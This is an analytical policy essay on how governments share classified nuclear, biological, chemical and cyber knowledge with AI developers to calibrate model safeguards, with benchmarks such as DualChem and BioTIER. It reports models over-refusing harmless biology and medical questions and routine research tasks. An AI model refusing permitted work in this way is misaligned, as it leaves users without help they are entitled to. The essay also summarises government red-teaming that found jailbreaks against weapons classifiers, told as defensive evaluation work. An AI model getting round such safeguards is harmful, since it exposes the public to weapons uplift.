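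Enclaves would add less to nuclear testing than to other kinds of testing, because agencies can already put a model in a secure environment and keep their questions from the developer. They would mainly protect the developer's model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building similar guarantees into AI hardware so that each side learns only the final result, but that result would still have the drawbacks of any summary.

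More ambitiously, a government could put its secret classifier in an enclave at the developer's data centre to screen live conversations. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that secure hardware is currently the only practical way to protect a language model while it runs, so an enclave would be more feasible than encrypted computation. Officials would first have to approve a commercial chip for classified material, and the classifier's verdicts would still gradually reveal the boundary.

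| Method | What reaches the developer | What stays behind | What the developer can do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator list | Topics and warning signs | Reasons, and topics too sensitive to name | Build and revise a classifier on its own | Undetectable gaps; one leak exposes the whole list |
| Expert labels | Verdicts on cases it supplied | The experts' reasons | Train and test a classifier | Misses dangers nobody asked about; a few labels disclose the line |
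| Tests in a secure environment | A score or verdict | Questions, answers and reasons | Decide on release and on broad safeguards | Doesn't show where to move the line; repeated scores act as labels |
| Cleared employees | The secret, but only to a few people | Explanations to their colleagues | Get informed advice on lists and tests | Staff can't explain their advice, and visible decisions act as labels |
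| Proxy questions | Questions near the boundary | The dangerous knowledge itself | Compare models and measure unlearning | Scores may mislead; many questions together outline the boundary |
| Hashed answers | Questions, and codes for the answers | The answers | Check whether a model knows them | Needs exact answers that are hard to guess; the questions are public |
| Matching against a hidden list | Match or no match | The list | Block exact matches | Can't handle paraphrase; needs limits on queries |
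| Zero-knowledge comparison | Confirmation that an object matches | The object's design | Nothing yet, for text | Needs a trusted original, and text has none |
| Tests in an enclave | An agreed result | The questions | Submit to outside tests without handing over the model | Relies on the hardware maker; a broken enclave leaks |

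## When a developer's own tests produce nuclear secrets

A developer that can't get help from a government agency might test its model's nuclear knowledge alone, by hiring physicists, writing difficult questions and reading the answers. American law makes this risky. Under the born-secret doctrine, which now rests on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, an answer about weapon design may be Restricted Data as soon as the model writes it, even if the model used only public sources. The company would then have a nuclear secret on an ordinary server, and its staff might not know.

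### Working out secrets from open sources

People derived nuclear secrets from public information long before chatbots existed. In the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment, named after whichever country might get the bomb next. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with doctorates, but no weapons experience or access to secrets, to design a nuclear weapon. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. Trained people given a few years could evidently design a credible weapon on paper without classified documents, but the experiment didn't test whether they could obtain the material or build the device.

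John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976, wanted to show that designing one took even less training. He called himself a below-average physics student and argued that if he could do it, almost any intelligent person could. He wanted to persuade the government to guard plutonium better. The government classified his paper, which suggests that officials took it seriously but doesn't prove that the design would have worked.

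The doctrine reached a court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and written an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing it. The government accepted that some of the information was public but argued that presenting certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked the article while the case went on.

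In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized nation avoid "blind alleys". To show how long a mistake can last, he described a French team in the late 1930s that left a basic point out of an equation, which no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. A bare list of hard steps is sensitive because it could also help someone avoid blind alleys. Warren also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which public facts mattered and asking the right questions. A capable language model could supply some of that skill to people who lack it.

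The secret came out within the year. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, identifying published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to Middle Tennessee State University. Another letter then disclosed the secret, and after a newspaper published that letter too, the government gave up. Morland's article appeared in November 1979.

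### From a magazine article to a model's weights

Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson apply this history to AI in their essay for Princeton's CITP. They argue that a model output explaining how to build a nuclear bomb may well communicate Restricted Data, and that drawing only on public sources would probably be no defence. The Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" violate the Act, so the government could intervene before the model was on sale.

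More surprisingly, Zhang and Henderson suggest that if the public could retrieve nuclear secrets from a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, the weights themselves might be born secret from the moment training put the information there. A company that keeps its weights private and filters the model's outputs might have to worry only about those outputs, but if it publishes the weights, it gives up that filter and can't take the release back.

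The Department of Energy's regulations give this reading some support. The eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, which is broad enough to cover a file of weights. The regulations also require the department to review anything that potentially contains Restricted Data before the person who has it releases it to the public. Taken literally, that could apply to an open release of a model's weights.

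The argument is strongest for a model that has memorised a secret and can repeat it, and weaker for one that works out the secret from ordinary physics when someone asks. The second kind of model resembles the student Phillips more than his paper, and the government classified only the paper. Zhang and Henderson leave open when a synthesis of public information becomes secret, and they single out AI systems that do research on their own as a case the government needs to examine.

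### Whether the argument would hold up in court

The regulations make the doctrine less automatic than its name implies. According to the eCFR, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify information that private people generate without a government contract, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision publicly without revealing details. Yet under the same regulations, new information within the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified until an official decides otherwise. One way to reconcile the two rules is to treat text that reproduces an existing secret as classified at once, and to require the Secretary's signature to classify a private company's new discovery. That would not help the company much, because its staff could not tell an existing secret from a new discovery.

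The Act's intent requirement limits it to people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the country or to benefit a foreign one. AI developers don't intend to help anyone build a bomb, so a case against one would depend on "reason to believe". Warren found that the magazine had such reason, and Zhang and Henderson read him as more or less assuming this once the government had shown that the article could do harm. They think a court might treat a developer the same way, especially one that had publicly warned about such risks, as Anthropic did in October 2024.

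This seems a stretch for an answer that nobody at the company has read. The magazine's editors knew what they wanted to print, and by the time of the ruling they knew why the government objected. A general warning that future models may be dangerous is much less specific than knowing that a particular paragraph would help a foreign weapons programme. But this distinction rewards ignorance, because a developer that tests its model thoroughly and finds alarming answers has more reason to believe they are harmful than one that never tested.

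The *Progressive* ruling is also a weak precedent. To get a preliminary injunction, the government had to show only that it was reasonably likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without the order. Judge Warren then weighed the potential harm to each side and the public interest. He relied on written statements from experts, decided against an independent panel, and ruled 19 days after first blocking the article. He expected the case to reach the Supreme Court, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it in a one-word entry on 1 October 1979 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). No higher court decided whether the government may classify what private citizens work out for themselves, and, as Zhang and Henderson acknowledge, the ruling does not bind other judges.

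Free speech is a further obstacle, because American courts presume it unconstitutional for the government to forbid publication in advance. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the government can overcome this presumption only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Warren thought it had met this standard. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation. Another judge might not find the danger so immediate, particularly if the text were one chatbot answer with no information about obtaining plutonium.

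Mark and Scher expect courts to protect most text that people produce with a language model as an extension of the user's own speech, but they doubt that weights would get the same protection. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that only a machine reads, which a federal appeals court declined to treat as speech in a case about encryption software. If they are right, the government could defend restrictions on weights more easily than restrictions on outputs under the Constitution. The Act would be easier to apply to outputs, because an explanation of a bomb design is plainly data about atomic weapons, while a court would need to be persuaded that the billions of numbers in a model's weights also qualify.

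Prosecutions over Restricted Data are rare, partly because a trial can expose more of the secret. Mark and Scher recount the case of Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 after giving an Israeli agent about 150 documents, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. Prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than with violating the Atomic Energy Act.

Prosecutors therefore seem unlikely to bring a criminal case against a developer over one stray answer. An injunction against the open release of a model seems much more plausible if government experts had found that it produced weapon designs. Most companies would fall somewhere between these cases, and their lawyers could not confidently tell them that testing alone was legally safe.

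### What a company can't find out alone

Automated testing makes accidentally producing a secret more likely because it generates so much text. Suppose a company generates 2,000 answers to difficult nuclear questions, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing Restricted Data. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The company would then have copies in its logs and backups, and perhaps on a contractor's laptop, but would not know which answer contained the data.

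Only someone with a clearance, acting with the government's permission, can tell the company whether its test answers match a secret. An uncleared physicist would not know which answers match, and a retired weapons designer who recognized a match would not be allowed to confirm it. The company could delete all the answers to limit the spread of a secret, but it would lose the results it ran the test to get.

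When a government reviewer comes across nuclear information that no classification guide covers, the department's Office of Classification has 30 days to decide whether it is already secret. A decision on new information can take 90 days, during which federal regulations require the reviewer's agency to protect the material at least as Secret. Those deadlines are too long for a company that wants to fix a model and test it again the same week. NNSA avoided much of this difficulty by testing Claude in a Top Secret environment.

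Questions can be classified too. In 1978, before the court case, Morland persuaded a congressman to send the Department of Energy some questions about plutonium production, and the department classified them. A set of test prompts that focused on the hardest parts of weapons work might also be classified. So might a list of public documents to remove from a model's training data, if the documents together revealed a secret, as those listed in the Argonne physicists' letter did.

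### Thresholds, and a process for smaller developers

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises born-secret questions, and guidance on how developers should test for them. They argue that private conversations with officials may work for a few large laboratories, but that smaller developers need a known way to request an evaluation. They would give priority to openly released models that may contain nuclear secrets, because a release can't be undone, and to systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research.

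The government already publishes a rough outline of the boundary. Under its regulations, basic science, most information about civilian reactors and general descriptions of how nuclear material is produced are presumed unclassified, while detailed weapon designs and the details of critical production steps are presumed classified. A small developer could use this outline to avoid the obvious problems. But the presumptions hold only "generally", and a model that gradually adds detail to a general description will at some point cross from unclassified to classified information. Publishing a threshold precise enough to identify that point would also reveal more about where the boundary lies.

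A threshold for seeking an evaluation could be much vaguer than the boundary itself. It might depend on how well a model does on unclassified physics problems, or on whether the developer plans to release the weights, and a weapons programme would learn nothing from either. This is probably the more workable version of the proposal.

In July 2026 two members of Congress proposed part of such a process. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct NNSA to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. The national laboratories would test whether models generate sensitive nuclear information or evade their safeguards. The Department of Energy would report to Congress within a year and annually after that. The programme would last seven years, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara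 Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026).

KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the bill counts "the generation of restricted data" as an AI nuclear incident. This is a sensible thing to look for, but a company could not recognise such an incident without the laboratories' help. The bill covers only the largest developers, chiefly those that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, and these are the most likely to have government contacts already. When the reporter asked about smaller companies, an aide to one of the sponsors cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that he said had collected millions of answers from American chatbots. If smaller models learn mainly from larger ones, testing the larger ones would help, but it would not reveal what a small developer's model had learned from other sources.

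State governments may not be able to fill the gap. Zhang and Henderson warn that the Atomic Energy Act might override state laws on nuclear information from AI, including parts of a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. If so, smaller developers would mostly have to wait for the federal government. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes officials improvising when they intervened over a model's cybersecurity risks, with no specific authority to block it and no concrete thresholds. For nuclear secrets, officials could try to use the Atomic Energy Act, which gives developers more reason to want written thresholds.

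Zhang and Henderson also question whether controlling information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps towards a weapon. Stricter plutonium controls, which Phillips wanted in 1976, would work whether or not anyone could tell which of a model's answers were secret.

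## Government channels for biological, chemical and cyber knowledge

Neither governments nor developers have announced an arrangement like the nuclear one in any other field. Governments have provided AI developers with laboratory studies, skilled testers who try to get around their safeguards, and help planning a chemistry test. In cybersecurity, the US government has set out to build its own secret test. Only the testers' work has led a developer to announce changes to its safeguards, and those changes made the safeguards harder to evade without clearly changing what they block.

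| Channel | What the government contributes | What the developer receives | Has anyone reported a change to a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos and OpenAI (biology) | Laboratories and scientists | Evidence of how much a model helps with practical work | No specific change |
| US and UK testing centres and Anthropic (mainly weapons safeguards) | Expert attackers | Weaknesses in its classifiers | Yes |
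| US testing centre and Scale AI (chemistry) | Choice of field, and advice on what to ask | Test results for about 30 models | No |
| National Security Agency (cyber) | A secret test and threshold | Possibly a verdict on a whole model | No |

### Biology in the laboratory

Written questions can measure what a model knows about biology, but they are a poor guide to whether it could help an untrained person, who would also need to handle living material without ruining it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had worked with wet labs, where people do hands-on experiments, in an earlier collaboration with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The collaboration aimed to assess whether OpenAI's most advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon.

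Later that year, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) described evaluations that the company and Los Alamos had developed for multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. This matters in laboratory work because a beginner whose cells have died may not know how to describe what went wrong, but can show the model a photograph.

Studies like this are slow, and their results can be hard to interpret. Suppose 20 beginners attempt a harmless procedure with a model's help and 12 succeed, while 6 of another 20 succeed using only the internet. The model appears to have doubled the success rate. But with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 11% of the time. Even a larger study would mainly show that the model as a whole was useful. To learn which of its answers a safeguard should block, observers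 would have to record where each person got stuck and what helped them continue.

Los Alamos contributed facilities and scientists, and OpenAI received evidence about risk. Neither has described a particular safeguard that changed as a result. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says only in general terms that its earlier projects with OpenAI "improved AI safety".

Los Alamos and OpenAI have most of what they would need for an arrangement closer to the nuclear one. Los Alamos planned to put OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer, and move the machine to a classified network that researchers from all three nuclear weapons laboratories could use. OpenAI has researchers with security clearances, and it said it expected the partnership to lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A cleared biologist could in principle test a model on Venado against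 classified knowledge, much as NNSA tested Claude. But the installation's stated purpose is research, and neither organisation mentions using it to calibrate ChatGPT's safeguards.

### Testers who attack the safeguards

CAISI has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It then added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

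Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the clearest example of what such an agreement can produce. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tested several versions of the company's constitutional classifiers, which are systems for stopping jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into giving help it should refuse). Anthropic introduced the classifiers with Claude Opus 4, mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

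The government testers found a range of weaknesses, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched individual flaws, and it redesigned the safeguard's structure to block similar attacks after one jailbreak worked across many kinds of harmful request. This is good evidence that government expertise can improve a weapons safeguard. Anthropic says the same, although it has an interest in presenting the partnership as a success.

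Knowledge about the boundary mostly went from Anthropic to the testers, the opposite direction from the nuclear case. Anthropic gave them its detailed content policies, including specific requests that it prohibits and the criteria for judging answers, along with live classifier scores and versions of Claude with no safeguards. The testers then tried to get past the boundary that Anthropic had already drawn. If Anthropic had put a dangerous subject on the harmless side, a user could have asked about it without a jailbreak, and testers looking for jailbreaks might have missed the mistake.

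Anthropic credits the two institutes with challenging its assumptions and pointing out where its threat models (accounts of who might do harm and how) needed more evidence. That comes closer to advice on the boundary. However, the company lists cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling as examples of what governments know, and it doesn't mention biology.

Defence bodies have also had a formal part in testing. In late 2024 the US Commerce Department set up the TRAINS Taskforce to research and test AI models for risks to national security and public safety. Government Technology reported that its remit covered radiological, chemical and biological security, and that it would draw on several federal agencies, including the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. People who might know biological secrets could therefore have influenced the tests, but this doesn't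 show that any of their secrets reached a developer, even in disguised form.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 goes further in involving intelligence agencies, but it aims to protect AI models, whereas weapons safeguards restrict what the models tell people. It directs the secretaries of defence and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI. This help could include joint testing and information sharing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

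None of the accounts from OpenAI, Los Alamos and Anthropic describes anyone turning classified biological knowledge into an indicator list or a classifier. This is only moderate evidence that nobody has done so. The nuclear testing ran for about seven months before Axios reported it, and a government might want to hide even the existence of a biological list. But Anthropic publicised the nuclear classifier as a model for others, and would have had similar reasons to publicise a biological one.

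Outsiders may learn even less in future. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, June 2026) cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. If those reports were right, the centre could find a biological danger and a developer could adjust its safeguards without the public hearing about either.

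### A chemistry test with a government partner

In February 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI systems, signed a joint research agreement with CAISSI. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 28 October 2026 Scale released DualChem, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) with 600 questions. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked each one. Experts from CAISSI and elsewhere in the government advised on the benchmark's scope and on how to categorize its questions.

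DualChem's questions are deliberately ambiguous, unlike those in many safety tests, which ask for something plainly harmful. The same answer could help a graduate student fix an experiment or help someone with worse intentions. The questions cover work such as designing, making and purifying molecules and checking the result. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, since the same process can yield good or bad materials.

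*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the roughly 30 models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored around 32% without a model and around 48% with one, a large gain for people who already had some training. But the questions cover chemistry with both legitimate and harmful uses, so the scores don't measure how much closer a model would bring someone to a weapon.

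The findings about judgement are more useful to safeguard developers than the scores. Models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose but still gave a substantive answer. Sehwag had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but told FedScoop that the results showed no such relationship. The models' ratings of each case's severity also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings.

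Simply instructing a model to refuse whatever it considers dangerous probably won't work if the model and the experts disagree about what is dangerous. A developer would do better to train the model, or a separate classifier, on the experts' ratings. Those ratings are the closest equivalent in chemistry to the labels that NNSA checked for Anthropic, and the chemists who gave them were free to explain them.

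But a developer that trained on DualChem would ruin it as a test. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, stressed that the company holds the data back so that models have never seen the questions, because models learn to do well on tests that circulate widely. Scale could get round this by writing a second set of questions with the same taxonomy and giving it to developers for training. Fenkell said the company could easily repeat the exercise in other fields. (Scale sells this kind of work, so one would expect it to say so.)

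The government's role was to choose the subject and say which questions were worth asking. Neither Scale nor FedScoop reports that officials supplied classified information or that any developer changed a safeguard after the results came out. DualChem is recent, and a developer would need more than a few weeks to respond.

### A secret test of hacking ability

In cybersecurity the US government has decided to use classified tests directly. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the process:

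1. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) develop a classified way to measure how capable an AI model is at cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of NSA decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
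4. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners.

The order says that this process does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Trump rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day period just before he was due to sign it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). In the same article, Christopher Koopman, who heads the policy organisation Abundance Institute, objected that a company that declined to hand over its model still could not decline the label, because NSA assigns the label using a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

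NSA's threshold classifies whole models, so the label, like other summary verdicts, doesn't show developers which answers a safeguard should block. Developers could also learn little by comparing verdicts over time, because they release only a few leading models a year and the order doesn't guarantee that they will receive the results.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. Detailed tests of offensive hacking could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. A secret test is also harder for developers to train on. But secrecy prevents customers, researchers and smaller developers from telling whether the government treats every company alike.

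Much dangerous cyber knowledge is not secret, which makes open testing possible. *CyberDualEval* (2026) built 430 tasks from software vulnerabilities and divided each into three phases, from analysing a weakness to writing code that exploits it, for 1,290 tasks in all. It scores each answer by how much it reduces the remaining effort needed for misuse. Because this measure applies to individual answers, it is closer to what a safeguard needs than an assessment of a whole model. The models tested did not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests.

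Developers may also know things about hacking that the government doesn't. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* cites reporting that by the summer of 2026 NSA was experimentally using a version of Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of US military networks. A nuclear weapons laboratory has little to learn about warheads from an AI company, but the company's model may find security flaws that no official knew about. The order therefore creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding and fixing such flaws.

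### The framework that nobody published

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official defended withholding the framework, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

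Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the White House's meetings with industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but does not clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. That wording might include biological risks, but the benchmark the order requires covers only cyber capabilities, so biological risks would need a different test.

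During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment where only certain employees could use it and their access would be logged in detail. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version. This makes the test more realistic but leaves little time to act on the results. NNSA and Anthropic took more than a year to go from first tests to a working classifier. A developer that learned of a problem on the last day of a 30-day review would probably have to either delay the release or block a whole subject.

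The framework leaves out open models, whose release a developer can't undo. This matters less while the most capable models are closed, but open models have lagged them by some months in capability.

Defense One reported in August that NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wanted access to "all the models" and said many conversations with industry were under way. He didn't name the companies, and his remarks did not establish that any had yet supplied a model under the programme. Participation also doesn't depend entirely on goodwill. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance.

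### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order gives the NSA director authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process can validate the result, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch mistakes.

A developer told only the verdict would have no way to find a scoring mistake. Suppose the secret test has 100 tasks and a model counts as covered if it completes 60. If a model completes 58 but faulty scoring software credits it with 3 more, NSA would wrongly label it covered. The opposite error would be worse, because a model that should have qualified would be released without the extra scrutiny, and its developer would have no reason to complain.

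NNSA's work with Anthropic had a similar weakness, because the agency that wrote the indicator list also confirmed the test labels. But Anthropic could see the nuclear labels and ask about any it didn't expect, while a company whose model is tested on NSA's benchmark may see neither the questions nor the score.

The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, organisations that do long-term research under government contracts. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards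 and Technology to publish the qualifications for a "trusted partner", because the order gives none.

This is a practical way to give an auditor the same secrets as whoever set the limit. The assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the government, because the Department of Defense would designate them, several already work for the agencies involved, and NSA is itself part of that department. An assessor might hesitate to contradict an important client. Publishing how often the assessors' verdicts differed from NSA's would be a partial safeguard, and would reveal nothing about the test's contents.

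### Private holders of biological knowledge

In biology, some of the most useful help for developers comes from organisations outside government, such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent engineered pandemics. Its specialists know enough about dangerous biology to write and interpret difficult tests, and no security clearance prevents them from discussing their work with a developer's engineers.

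Scale AI worked with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley to compare novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, across several models and benchmarks (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The novices with models consistently did better. On several benchmarks they also beat trained experts, and the models' refusals did not seem to hold them back much.

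That last finding bears directly on safeguards, and the researchers did not need classified information to reach it. However, all the tasks could be done at a computer, so the study did not measure hands-on laboratory skill, which Los Alamos can test. It also can't show whether the refusals covered the wrong requests or were merely easy to bypass.

Private testers have to keep writing harder questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks in existing benchmarks no longer provided any information about new models' capabilities. The tasks that still distinguished between models were difficult, and recent gains were concentrated in tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risks. As easier questions stop being useful, the remaining ones come closer to the knowledge that safeguards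 are supposed to protect, so a leak becomes more serious.

In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, without making them. The software that DNA companies use to check orders failed to recognise many of the redesigned versions. The team told makers of screening software about the problem before publication, and they updated their products. The updated software caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to still work.

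Because the data could help both defenders and attackers, the researchers published the general findings and left the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Anyone who wants the material applies to IBBIS, which checks who they are and why they need it. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and approved users sign agreements that limit what they may do with it. IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger declines.

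This resembles the nuclear classifier in its effect more than any of the government channels for biology do. People who knew where the safeguard's boundary was failing told the companies that maintain it, and those companies moved the boundary. But this safeguard screens DNA orders rather than conversations, and the knowledge came from a company's own research. IBBIS also gives approved users the data itself, while SecureDNA tries to hide its list even from the companies that screen against it.

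IBBIS has fewer ways than a government to keep the material safe. It can check an applicant's employer and publications, but it can't run a security clearance investigation. Someone who leaked the data would mainly face the consequences of breaking an agreement, rather than the prison sentence that could follow from leaking a classified biological secret. If a government has learned from intelligence which biological methods a hostile programme is trying, IBBIS and SecureBio also can't include that information in their tests unless the government shares it with them.

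## Whether biology should have a similar channel

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for a biological channel. Rebecca Hersman used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction. She wants the US government and AI companies to set up an AI Threat Fusion Center, where cleared people from both sides would share classified threat information, test models and help design classifiers. She would start with biology, where she says government and industry have no established way to share such information.

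The case for copying the nuclear arrangement rests on five claims:

1. Governments know things about biological weapons that AI developers don't.
2. That knowledge shows where the boundary lies.
3. Officials can turn it into a list that they can share.
4. It is safe to give developers the list.
5. Developers can rely on a government to supply it.

Each claim is weaker for biology than for nuclear weapons, and the second and third are much weaker.

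### What governments know about biology

The United States made biological weapons until President Nixon ended the programme in 1969. The Soviet Union ran a much larger programme in secret for about two decades after signing the treaty that bans such weapons. These programmes worked on problems that no hospital or university has reason to study, and governments still hold records of what failed as well as what worked. But the American records predate modern genetic engineering, so they are a poor guide to how much a language model could help someone build a biological weapon today.

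Defensive research is more recent. Government laboratories study how an attack might work so that they can prepare vaccines and detectors, and they don't publish everything they find. Intelligence agencies may also know who is trying to build a weapon and where they are stuck. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that AI companies lack this intelligence and have concentrated too much on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus, and too little on states, terrorist groups and agents that don't spread from person to person. Hiring more virologists would not alone correct that imbalance.

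Intelligence about biological weapons can also be badly wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government claimed publicly that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making them, but it had none. A developer that built a safeguard around a similar mistake would have no way to discover the error.

Biologists outside government know a great deal too, and they are freer to talk than nuclear physicists. Biology has no born-secret rule, so a university virologist who learns something dangerous can usually discuss it with an AI company, subject to export controls.

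SecureBio's *BioTIER* benchmark shows how far civilians can get in calibrating safeguards. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists with doctorates write 542 questions, which they sorted into three sets. Models should refuse the 249 questions that could contribute to a catastrophe, whoever asks. They should answer another 149, about research with both good and bad uses, only for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many are close to the boundary, and models should answer them for everyone.

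Marshall and colleagues put the questions to 52 models. On one dangerous subject, most models answered every question. Even the four most cautious models, all versions of Claude, did badly on this subject, which accounted for 42% to 45% of the questions they answered but should have refused. A non-profit therefore found a gap in nearly every developer's safeguards, apparently without any government secrets.

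Some classified material probably still matters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, urges the national laboratories and the government's AI testing centre (formerly CAISI) to continue using classified datasets to evaluate models' chemical and biological risks. The word "continue" implies that this work is already under way. But outsiders know much of the biology, so the government's clearest advantage seems to be knowing who wants a weapon and what has gone wrong in their attempts.

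### Whether that knowledge marks the boundary

Nuclear reactors and weapons share a lot of physics, but few people outside weapons work need the details closest to the boundary between the two. In biology, many of the people who need the equivalent details are trying to prevent disease. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to "create a bioweapon".

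The BioTIER results show the trouble this overlap causes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions that Marshall and colleagues wanted refused, more than any other model. But it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, wrongly refusing about 34 of the 144. Its mistakes clustered near the boundary between harmful and harmless questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that defining this boundary better would probably help.

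This supports a channel only if the better definition depends on secrets, and many of the mistakes seem too basic to require them. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused ordinary medical licensing exam questions in subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology. Those refusals came before Anthropic loosened its biology classifier in August. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that, when asked directly, models refused routine research tasks more often than tasks that concealed a hazard. A developer could fix such mistakes by consulting any competent biologist.

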